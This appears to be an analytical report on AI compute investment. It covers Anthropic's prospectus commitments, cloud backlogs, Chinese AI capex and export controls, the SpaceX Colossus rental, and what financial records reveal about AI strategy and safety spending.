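The reported totals come from different versions of the prospectus and count different things. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) gave a total in September, before the public filing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) used the first public version. The last row of the table comes from *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

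| Total | Source | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $518 billion | Almazora | Compute deals disclosed by late September |
| $542 to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of agreements, plus an estimated $125 to $150 billion for later capacity |
| $750 billion | Parekh | About $450 billion of cloud contracts, over $160 billion of Broadcom leases and up to $150 billion of deals under negotiation |
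| About $800 billion | Parekh, Mowshowitz | Commitments in the first public filing |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same measure, updated on 10 November |

Some reports put Anthropic's total purchase commitments at about $637 billion. This figure probably leaves out deals still under negotiation, because it is close to the sum of the $161 billion of Broadcom leases and $475 billion of cloud purchases reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

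Kahn says that Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. The first filing's amounts for the four companies add up to that total, but they include the full $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, which is a maximum. Without it, the minimum is $269.4 billion.

Forlini dates the $417 billion of agreements to 31 December 2025, which can't be right. On that date, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't started, according to Global Data Center Hub. Six months later, the purchase commitments had grown to $265.6 billion and the leases to $321.4 billion. A forecast of Anthropic's computing based on the 2025 figures would have been far too low.

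The latest total leaves out the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed amount, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

### How much is binding, and when

Of the $895.4 billion in the 2 November filing, $213.8 billion depends on conditions or comes from contracts that someone has a right to end. For example, *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Lambda's contract loses $34.9 billion if Lambda can't secure a lease on its facility, that Nscale only has to make its "best efforts" to find financing, and that AMD's deal depends partly on price. The other $681.6 billion is firmer, though Anthropic will owe much of it only as suppliers deliver.

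Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI should cost about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, or $37 billion a year, but either side can end them as early as about April or May 2027. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion on all its commitments in the year to September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion of that to longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is probably what Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI up to the earliest exit dates. If so, the $895.4 billion leaves out most of the $120.5 billion that Anthropic could spend with SpaceXAI.

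SpaceXAI also has the right to cancel the contracts. If it did so in spring 2027, Anthropic would lose this capacity before most of the conditional projects were due to replace it.

In the latest filing, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments after the first year therefore average about $117 billion a year through 2030, 1.7 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The remaining $449.3 billion is spread over 2031 to 2045, averaging $30 billion a year.

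Anthropic can afford the early payments. It had roughly $200 billion after its share sale, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had received another $12.2 billion for 147 million additional shares that the banks had an option to buy. This money alone could cover the first two years of commitments, if Anthropic spent it on nothing else.

### Customers can leave sooner

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for $10.8 billion of future purchases, equal to about two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

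Few customers seem to want to leave Anthropic. It reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier (Rijo). But two customers provided about a fifth of its first-half revenue, and Parekh reports that Microsoft and Meta have already cut their spending on Claude. Anthropic is trying to reduce the risk of losing business by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

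Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned its computing around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. EconoTimes cites the remark in its report on the $900.9 billion in commitments, but Anthropic signed most of them later, so the remark isn't evidence that it could pay for them in that case.

### Google's and Nvidia's own commitments

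Suppliers have also made large commitments to future purchases. Google had $924 billion of them at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that hadn't started and other obligations, according to its earnings call, which Fitzgerald quotes.

The $924 billion is about 4.6 times the capex Google plans for 2026, but it doesn't equal 4.6 years of similar spending on Google's own data centers, because the agreements also cover energy and inventory, including parts for TPU systems that Google will sell. The commitments are still strong evidence that Google expects to need far more computing, since it has promised its own money to get it.

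Nvidia's supply commitments reportedly rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, but the $390 billion figure needs checking against its filing for the October quarter. If it is right, the commitments equal about 13 times Nvidia's cost of goods sold that quarter, which would suggest it expects sales to keep growing for years. They are weaker evidence than take-or-pay contracts because Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of them.

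### Backlogs depend on a few customers

A cloud company's backlog is spending its customers have committed to. Only Amazon's figure in the table is recent. The others come from results for late 2025, so they are more useful for showing how much the cloud companies depend on a few customers than for ranking them today.

| Supplier | Backlog | Date | Dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
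| Amazon (AWS) | $578 billion | September 2026 | Up to 24% OpenAI and 19% Anthropic |
| Microsoft, commercial customers | $625 billion | December 2025 | About 45% OpenAI |
| Oracle | $523 billion | November 2025 | Up to 57% OpenAI |
| Google Cloud | $240 billion | December 2025 | Not published |

AWS's backlog more than doubled in nine months, from $244 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion accounts for up to a third of the increase. The estimate of OpenAI's share of AWS's backlog assumes that none of the $138 billion OpenAI had agreed to spend there by early 2026 has yet become revenue. The estimate that OpenAI accounted for 57% of Oracle's backlog assumes that the backlog included all of an OpenAI contract that the Wall Street Journal put at $300 billion.

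Anthropic signed its current Google Cloud contract in March 2026, after the date in the table. The contract's minimum commitment equals half of Google Cloud's backlog at the end of 2025.

These shares make backlogs a less reliable forecast than their size suggests. Thousands of ordinary companies are unlikely to stop paying at once, but Oracle's backlog could lose more than half its value if OpenAI ran short of money. Since OpenAI relies on investors to cover its costs, much of the backlog also depends on those investors.

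SpaceX has a similar problem with a shorter contract. According to Cape Fear Advisors, one unnamed customer provided $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. The amount matches Anthropic's bill for short-term computing that quarter, so SpaceX may well have received most of that money.

### One deal in four totals

Anthropic's contract with Amazon is an example of how the same computing ends up in several large numbers.

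| Total | Size | How the Amazon contract enters it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's commitments | $900.9 billion | As up to $110 billion of future purchases |
| AWS's backlog | $578 billion | As up to $110 billion of future sales |
| Amazon's leases that haven't started | $165 billion | Through any buildings Amazon rents to serve Anthropic |
| The Bank of England's estimate of hyperscalers' exposure | Just over $4 trillion | Through the same leases, plus Amazon's orders for equipment |

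Adding the top two rows counts the same $110 billion twice. Adding the other rows also mixes Anthropic's future payments with the money Amazon must spend to earn them.

This overlap is hard to remove because companies often don't name each other. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 supply, investment or hosting relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Akamai, for instance, disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai.

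### What happened to earlier announcements

In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in US data centers for OpenAI over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately." They named partners and a first site in Abilene, Texas, but most of the money and buildings were not yet under contract.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity. This deal accounts for most of Oracle's dependence on OpenAI. In September, the partners announced five more sites and said they had planned nearly 7 gigawatts in total, at a cost of more than $400 billion over three years.

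Stargate has so far delivered far less computing than the 10 gigawatts its partners aimed for. The Abilene site is running, but OpenAI's capacity from all suppliers grew by 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. Even if all of that growth came from Stargate, it would be 13% of the target. The project still has about two years left, but the delayed Oracle campus in New Mexico is probably one of the five sites.

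Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI changed more. It covered an investment by Nvidia of up to $100 billion and at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems for OpenAI, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. Two months after the announcement, Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that it might never sign a final agreement, and the investment later shrank to $30 billion.

OpenAI could still buy as many chips despite the smaller investment, because it can pay for them with other money. Nvidia said in November that it had shipped Vera Rubin, the system planned for the first gigawatt, but that doesn't show how many systems OpenAI has received or switched on.

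### How much weight each type deserves

Take-or-pay contracts with payments due within a year deserve the most weight. Anthropic's 2 November filing showed $65.5 billion due in the year to September 2027, excluding conditional commitments, which is 66% more than its annualized third-quarter compute expense. Actual spending will probably be higher still, because Anthropic can add short-term capacity and its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

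Take-or-pay payments due after 2030 deserve much less weight. They depend on the buyer still having the money, and both sides may prefer renegotiating to a default. Parekh says some former bitcoin miners building data centers for Anthropic have already renegotiated leases and pushed back delivery dates.

The safest forecast from a cancelable order counts only the payments due before the buyer can leave. On that basis, about $20 billion of SpaceXAI's $120.5 billion counts, although Anthropic may well stay if it is still short of computing. A contract that depends on financing or a site deserves little weight until the supplier has both.

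Options and letters of intent are better evidence of what companies want than of what they will buy. The Nvidia letter showed that the two companies wanted to work together, but it was a poor predictor of how much Nvidia would invest.

Announcements are the least reliable evidence of where computing will go. Parekh cites an estimate from the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of the planned US data-center pipeline is credible. Stargate's record suggests that money should be counted only after a contract is signed, and computing capacity only after power and chips are on site.

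## How much do the records show about AI investment in China?

Alibaba and Tencent together reported about $19.7 billion of capital spending for the third quarter of 2026, roughly 9% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent. The real gap is probably smaller, because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private and doesn't publish its figures, and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad don't count as capital spending.

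### Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu

The dollar amounts in the table use the rate in Alibaba's results, about 6.70 yuan to the dollar.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | In dollars | Change in a year | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan | $7.5 billion | +60% | 19% |
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan | $12.1 billion | +527% | 39% |

Alibaba gave four reasons for its increase in capital spending, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), a Chinese news report. It was adding capacity faster, paying more for chip components, buying more ordinary processors for AI agents, and placing orders at uneven times. Only the faster expansion and the additional processors mean more computing.

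The timing is uneven. Alibaba had spent 67.8 billion yuan in the previous quarter, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). In two quarters it spent nearly a third of the 380 billion yuan it had once planned for three years. Its free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in the third quarter, and it doesn't expect positive cash flow until the second half of 2028.

Tencent's capital spending grew 527% from a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). That figure is a poor measure of how fast its computing is growing, because Tencent spent only about 13 billion yuan in the year-earlier quarter and much of the new spending was advance payment to suppliers. James Mitchell, a Tencent executive, told analysts that payments in the second and third quarters were abnormally high and that prepayments would decline, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s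 Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Microsoft counts equipment when it arrives, so it would have left these prepayments out.

Tencent's capex also covers land use rights, office campuses and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). Some of its computing is for other companies. In its results announcement, Tencent attributes faster cloud growth partly to allocating more capacity to chip rental.

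Baidu is harder to include because 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026) gives no capex, though it reports that Baidu's revenue from renting out AI chips rose 191% in a year. The missing figure hardly affects the comparison because Baidu is small. If it had spent 40% of its revenue on capex, as Google did, that would be $1.8 billion, or less than 1% of the American total.

Unlike Google and Meta, Alibaba publishes a separate result for its AI lab and applications. This business had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan in the quarter, so its costs were about 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion). Those costs include salaries and marketing as well as computing, and Alibaba attributed part of the increase in the loss to the cost of running its Qwen app.

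### ByteDance

Everything known about ByteDance's AI budget comes from unnamed sources. In May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that the company had raised its spending plan for the year, with a larger share for Chinese chips. By September it was considering spending up to $70 billion, more than twice what it spent in 2025, according to *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (鞭牛士, 2026). *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) adds that the figure could reach $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions stay good.

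The $70 billion is the top of a range under discussion, so it shouldn't be added to a total as if ByteDance had spent it. Still, the company could plausibly pay for it. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* puts its profit in the first half of 2026 at $20 billion. 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) gives a net margin of 16.7%, which implies revenue of about $120 billion in those six months. At that pace, $70 billion would be 29% of annual revenue, between Alibaba's share and Tencent's.

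It would also be well above a year's profit, which helps explain the $29.6 billion loan ByteDance arranged in September. The banks hadn't signed the agreement when the reports came out, and the loan's stated purpose was general corporate use rather than AI.

### Compared with the American companies

| What the Chinese total includes | Chinese capex, Q3 2026 | Share of the four US companies' capex |
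| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba and Tencent | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| The same, plus ByteDance at its 2025 pace | Under $28.5 billion | Under 14% |
| The same, plus ByteDance at $70 billion a year | $37.2 billion | 18% |

The ByteDance rows divide its annual spending equally over four quarters, though the company probably didn't spend it that evenly. The figures depend far more on whether ByteDance is included, and at what amount, than on the exchange rate. A 5% move in the yuan would change the first row by only $1 billion.

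The American figures also leave out Oracle, SpaceX and the neoclouds, which all spend heavily on AI hardware. Adding private and smaller companies only to the Chinese figures would therefore make China look closer to the US than it is.

### Nvidia's shrinking China business

Nvidia's accounts used to be a good outside check on Chinese purchases, but export controls have made them much less useful. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier American rules, but in April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to sell it to China.

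| Period | What happened | Effect on Nvidia's figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter to April 2025 | New license requirement | $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and orders to suppliers |
| Quarter to July 2025 | H20 sales fell by $4 billion | Data-center compute revenue down 1% from the previous quarter |
| August 2025 | Some Chinese customers had licenses | $2 to $5 billion of possible H20 sales, left out of the forecast |
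| Quarter to October 2025 | Large orders never came | About $50 million of H20 sales |
| August 2026 | Forecast for the quarter to October 2026 | No data-center compute revenue from China |

Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* (2025) has the July 2025 figures, and Fortune (2025) has the range of possible sales. Asianet Newsable reported that Nvidia hadn't resumed H20 sales even though some customers had received licenses. According to VectorShift's summary of the following earnings call, geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition kept the large orders from coming in. The summary also includes Jensen Huang's estimate that China could be worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia.

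American policy then loosened. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licenses for certain chips would be refused with case-by-case review. According to the text in the Federal Register, however, a vendor could ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a chip as it shipped to customers in the United States, and buyers had to screen out unauthorized remote users.

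Seven months later, Nvidia still assumed no data-center compute revenue from China in its forecast, and it makes the same assumption in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027. The assumption is cautious, and any licensed sales would add to the forecast revenue. It covers only data-center compute products and is not an estimate of how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies use.

### Where the customer is and where the chip is

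A single sale can involve four or five countries. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer buys Nvidia chips, builds them into servers and sells them to a Singapore company, which installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a developer in Beijing. Nvidia's old table, based on billing addresses, might have put the sale under Taiwan or Singapore. Its current table, based on headquarters, puts it under Taiwan. Neither table lists it under Malaysia, where the chips are, or China, where the user is.

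The old table overstated Singapore's size as an AI market. Customers there accounted for $10.1 billion of billings in the quarter to July 2025, but Nvidia said the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere," according to Fortune (2025). More than 99% of the restricted data-center chips billed to Singapore were for American customers. China's billings were $2.8 billion. China accounted for a low single-digit percentage of Nvidia's $41.1 billion of data-center revenue that quarter, or at most about $1.6 billion, so a good part of the $2.8 billion was probably for other products, such as gaming chips.

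The newer table can mislead in the opposite direction. In the quarter to July 2026, subtracting the other regions from Nvidia's total leaves $7.8 billion for direct customers with headquarters in China. Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centers was $7.2 billion, so at least $0.6 billion of the Chinese figure, and surely much more, was for data-center products. Some of this may have been networking or licensed sales. Chinese server makers also likely bought chips for machines they sold elsewhere.

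### Chinese chips

If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's best chips, they have to spend part of their capex on domestic ones. Three companies' records help show how many domestic chips there are, though none includes a count.

Cambricon, a listed designer of AI chips, had revenue of about 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. That was about $0.4 billion, compared with $80 billion in data-center revenue for Nvidia over roughly the same period. Cambricon's growth is a sign of how quickly Chinese buyers are switching, but its sales were far too small to replace Nvidia's.

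SMIC, China's largest foundry, had capex of $7.3 billion in 2024, equal to 91% of its $8.0 billion revenue, which is a sign of very fast expansion. But SMIC also makes chips for phones, cars and appliances, and doesn't report AI chips separately. Adding its capex to Alibaba's would double-count some of the investment.

Huawei probably makes the most AI chips in China, but outsiders disagree about how many. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Kessler had an interest in giving a low number, since it suggests that the controls work.

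A 910C has about 0.4 times the computing power of an H100 by Epoch AI's method, so the two estimates for 2025 come to 80,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1% of the computing power that chip vendors sold worldwide that year. The 2026 plan would come to 240,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei also makes other AI chips, but even three times that amount would be about 3% of the 25 million or more that vendors would sell worldwide that year if recent growth continued.

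### What public accounts leave out

| Gap | Effect on a comparison based on public capex |
| --- | --- |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Understates the computing China uses |
| Smuggled chips | Understates the computing China has |
| Private companies | Understates both sides, and probably China more because of ByteDance |
| State funds | Understates China, unless the money goes through a listed company |
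| Prepayments | Overstates what China has received so far |
| Weaker or more expensive chips | Overstates the computing that Chinese spending buys |

Overseas rental may be the largest of these gaps after ByteDance. If a Chinese company rents a $10 billion cluster in Malaysia for $3 billion a year, its capex doesn't change, even though the cluster costs half as much as Alibaba and Tencent spent in the quarter. Readers of its accounts usually can't separate the rent from other costs.

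American rules encouraged this arrangement. A company headquartered in China needs a license to receive advanced American chips, even at a site abroad, according to a law firm's summary of guidance from May (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). But the rules on physical exports didn't cover Chinese customers who used someone else's chips over the internet. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close the gap. It took effect immediately and requires overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also adds license requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

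The department gave no figure for how much computing Chinese companies rent this way, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out. If data centers identify their users, regulators will have much better numbers than investors do, though they may not publish them.

Smuggling is even harder to measure, and it can overlap with rental. Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting chips to China, also rents computing in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. In either case, Nvidia would report the right total revenue but assign it to the wrong country. Estimates of chip ownership based on vendors' revenue would contain the same error, crediting the chips to an owner outside China. Smugglers also charge extra for the risk, so an estimate of the number of chips based on a leaked record of what a Chinese buyer paid would be too high.

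State money is easy to count twice or miss. China's third national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, mainly backs chipmakers and their suppliers. If the fund buys new shares in a listed foundry and the foundry spends the money on equipment, that spending is already in the foundry's capex. A data center that a local government pays for directly doesn't appear in any company's capex, and it may have few users.

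### Spending and capability

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American models that customers can use. Capex alone would suggest a much longer lag. The four American companies spent 5.6 times as much as the Chinese companies if ByteDance is spending at its highest reported rate, and almost 11 times as much if ByteDance is left out. New computing power has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate it takes 1.9 years to grow 5.6-fold and 2.6 years to grow 11-fold.

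Chinese computing missing from the records must explain part of the difference, but there would have to be an enormous amount of it to explain all of it. A better explanation is that much American capex pays for serving customers and choosing advertisements rather than training the best model. MiniMax and Z.ai build competitive models with a small fraction of Anthropic's research budget.

Chinese developers can also spend less on experiments by learning from methods others published and from American models' answers. So the narrow gap isn't proof that the extra American spending is wasted, because the leaders may be paying for discoveries that make it cheaper to follow them.

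A shortage of computing is more likely to limit how much a company can sell. According to 饶, Alibaba's AI cloud revenue grew 53% in the third quarter, but its chief executive, Wu Yongming, set a target of only 30% to 45% for next year, citing the new export rules and uncertain supplies. Wu said the company might also cut its long-term targets for computing and investment. If it does, its capex will fall because it can't get enough chips, even though its customers want more computing.

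## Can a company's AI strategy be read from its financial records?

A company's AI strategy can be read only in part from its financial records. They can show that a company expects to need much more computing, but most of them fit several plans equally well. For instance, a fall in capital spending could mean a loss of interest in AI or, as it might at Alibaba, a shortage of chips.

A financial record is evidence for one AI strategy over another only if a company following the first would be more likely to produce it. A record that fits one strategy may fit the other just as well.

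### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns this principle into arithmetic:

odds after seeing the record = odds before × (probability of the record under strategy A ÷ its probability under strategy B)

The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a company is adding a lot of computing capacity, either mostly for research, to train stronger models (strategy A), or mostly for customers, to meet their demand (strategy B). An analyst starts by giving each strategy a 50% chance, then learns that the company's capex rose 80% in a year and that research takes 70% of its compute. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

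| Record | Probability if building to train | Probability if building for customers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of "building to train" afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capex up 80% | 60% | 55% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Research takes 70% of compute | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| Both | – | – | 5.5 | 85% |

The rise in capex barely helps distinguish the two strategies, because both require chips and buildings. The research share is much more informative, because a company that mainly wanted to serve customers would be unlikely to use so little of its compute for them. The last row multiplies the two ratios, which is valid only if, under each strategy, neither record makes the other more or less likely.

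The result depends heavily on the 10%. A company can build for customers who haven't arrived yet, and until they do, research will take most of its compute. Z.ai's research share was 95% when it had hardly any revenue. If the analyst raises the 10% to 25%, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the chance of "building to train" falls to 67%.

The share of compute spent on research also shows how a company uses the chips it has, while an analyst wants to know what the next ones are for. At Anthropic, these uses probably differed in 2026. Research took most of its compute budget in the first half of the year, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had planned for 10-fold growth and seen "80x growth per year in revenue and usage" in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). (Anything that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.) Anthropic was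 already restricting subscribers' use at peak hours, and it then rented a whole data center from Elon Musk's SpaceX, mainly to relieve this shortage.

Someone who applied Anthropic's research share to that deal would probably have misjudged its purpose. Even a correct judgment might become outdated, because Anthropic can move customers onto the rented chips and use the freed chips for research.

### The Colossus rental

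xAI, Musk's AI developer, built the Colossus data centers to train and run its Grok models. It merged with SpaceX in February 2026. Colossus 1 and 2 had about 550,000 H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reported that xAI aimed to expand Colossus 2 alone to about 1.4 million.

Anthropic announced in May that it would rent all of Colossus 1, although this spending would have led an observer to expect that Grok would fill the new capacity and that xAI would soon want more. By June, the deal had grown to about 325,000 chips across both sites for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Google also agreed to rent about 110,000 chips for $920 million a month from October, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), a Chinese news report.

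Bayes' rule wouldn't have helped the observer, because it only divides probability among the strategies the observer had listed, and renting data centers to rivals wasn't one of them. The spending may have been a good guide to what Musk wanted when he ordered the chips, but a data center can remain in use after the plan it was built for has changed.

There are several explanations for the change:

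- **Technical trouble.** SpaceX had latency problems when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away, and the site mixed different generations of chips. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, takes this from a Bloomberg report.
- **Weak demand.** Grok used only 11% of Colossus 1's computing power, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026), a column that blames a lack of users. The figure could also mean that the chips were busy but running far below their top speed, which would fit the technical explanation better.
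- **The share sale.** SpaceX was about to go public, and rent from Anthropic and Google gave it fast-growing revenue to show investors. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks this probably played a part, along with a real shortage of computing and SpaceX's skill at building data centers.

All of these would look the same in the accounts, with capex first and rent later. Data on how heavily xAI used its chips would have given an earlier warning, but companies rarely publish such data.

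SpaceX's revenue now shows the change clearly. Its "AI Solutions and Infrastructure" revenue rose 830% in a year to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026). If Bloomberg is right that Anthropic is SpaceX's largest customer, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion of this, about two-thirds.

Readers can still infer too much from the segment. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX makes more than half its money from these rentals, but Ehsan attributes that share to the whole AI unit, which also sells Grok. For the two tenants to provide half of SpaceX's $14.6 billion, Google would have had to pay about $2.3 billion in the third quarter, over 80% of its full rate, which didn't start until October.

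### Musk's plans and SpaceX's numbers

Musk wrote in May that he would "never give up" on AI and that the Anthropic rental was a short-term deal, according to *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026), an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes Grok 5 as in training at Colossus 2.

The rental has since become larger and harder to leave. Under the June terms, either side could give 90 days' notice from about August. Under the terms Anthropic disclosed in October, the monthly price is 2.5 times as high once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, and neither side can give notice before January 2027. SpaceX doesn't seem to be preparing to take its chips back soon.

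But it doesn't prove that SpaceX has given up, either. Colossus 2 has grown so much that Grok may have as much computing power as before, though the filings don't show how much of the site tenants use. SpaceX also shut a project on AI companions in September and moved engineers from another project to Grok's core abilities, according to Ehsan. Its plan to invest $74 billion in data centers in Arizona and Texas fits either strategy, since the company could use them for Grok or for tenants.

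Musk told his staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks," according to New York Times reporting that Ehsan cites. Anthropic's June contract brought in about $3,800 per chip a month and Google's about $8,400, perhaps because Google gets newer chips. Grok would have to earn that much from the same chips to justify keeping them.

### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

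Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research, since some of it may be code nobody would have bothered to write before.

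No line item in the accounts summarized so far can confirm that research has sped up, because each would probably have changed in the same way even if research hadn't.

| Line | If AI speeds up research | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research compute | Rises, because AI agents run more experiments | Rises, because larger models cost more to train |
| Researchers' pay | Rises if each researcher gets more done, or falls if the company needs fewer | Rises as the company hires |
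| Revenue | Rises as better models arrive sooner | Rises as more businesses adopt existing models |

Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research, which is consistent with its plan to close the loop. If it had spent only 5%, few people would believe that this was its main aim. But almost any company training large models would spend enough on research to be consistent with such a plan.

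A better test would require data on how much compute Anthropic's researchers use through Claude, and an outside measure of progress per dollar over several generations of models. Even then, the results might come late. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic admitted in the amended prospectus that it had failed to notice large increases in the pace of its own research when they happened. If Anthropic missed them with all its internal data, outsiders are unlikely to find them in quarterly totals.

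### Looking for safety research

Safety research includes work on making AI systems follow their developers' intentions, understanding how they work and preventing misuse. None of the reported cost breakdowns for Anthropic, OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai lists spending on it separately. Google and Meta don't publish full accounts for their AI labs. US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development expense, but not to divide it by topic.

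Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might make it seem the most likely company to publish such a figure, but that status doesn't set a minimum budget for safety. It legally requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus gives this purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

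A published figure for safety spending would also depend on what the company counted as safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but training it to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic's total research spending was $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026. If a narrow definition covered 2% of this and a broad one 20%, Anthropic could report either about $200 million or nearly $2 billion for the same work. Two developers' figures would be comparable only if they used the same definition.

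A company loses sales when it delays a model to test it or bans customers, and this cost of safety never appears as an expense. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If Anthropic cut all of them off, its accounts would show only lower revenue. Many of these violations may have nothing to do with safety, so the figure is at best a rough upper limit on what enforcing the safety rules would cost.

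If a company doesn't mention safety spending, that is weak evidence that it spends little. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to look like a normal business to investors. If he's right, Anthropic may be doing more for safety than the prospectus suggests.

### Does more spending buy a better model?

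OpenAI spent about 2.4 times as much as Anthropic on cloud computing in 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Ranking the two companies' future models by their 2025 spending would have put OpenAI clearly ahead.

The tie is weaker evidence against the importance of compute than it looks. Anthropic paid less per unit of compute, so OpenAI had only about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so that lead amounts to less than four months of growth, which a few good research decisions could easily offset.

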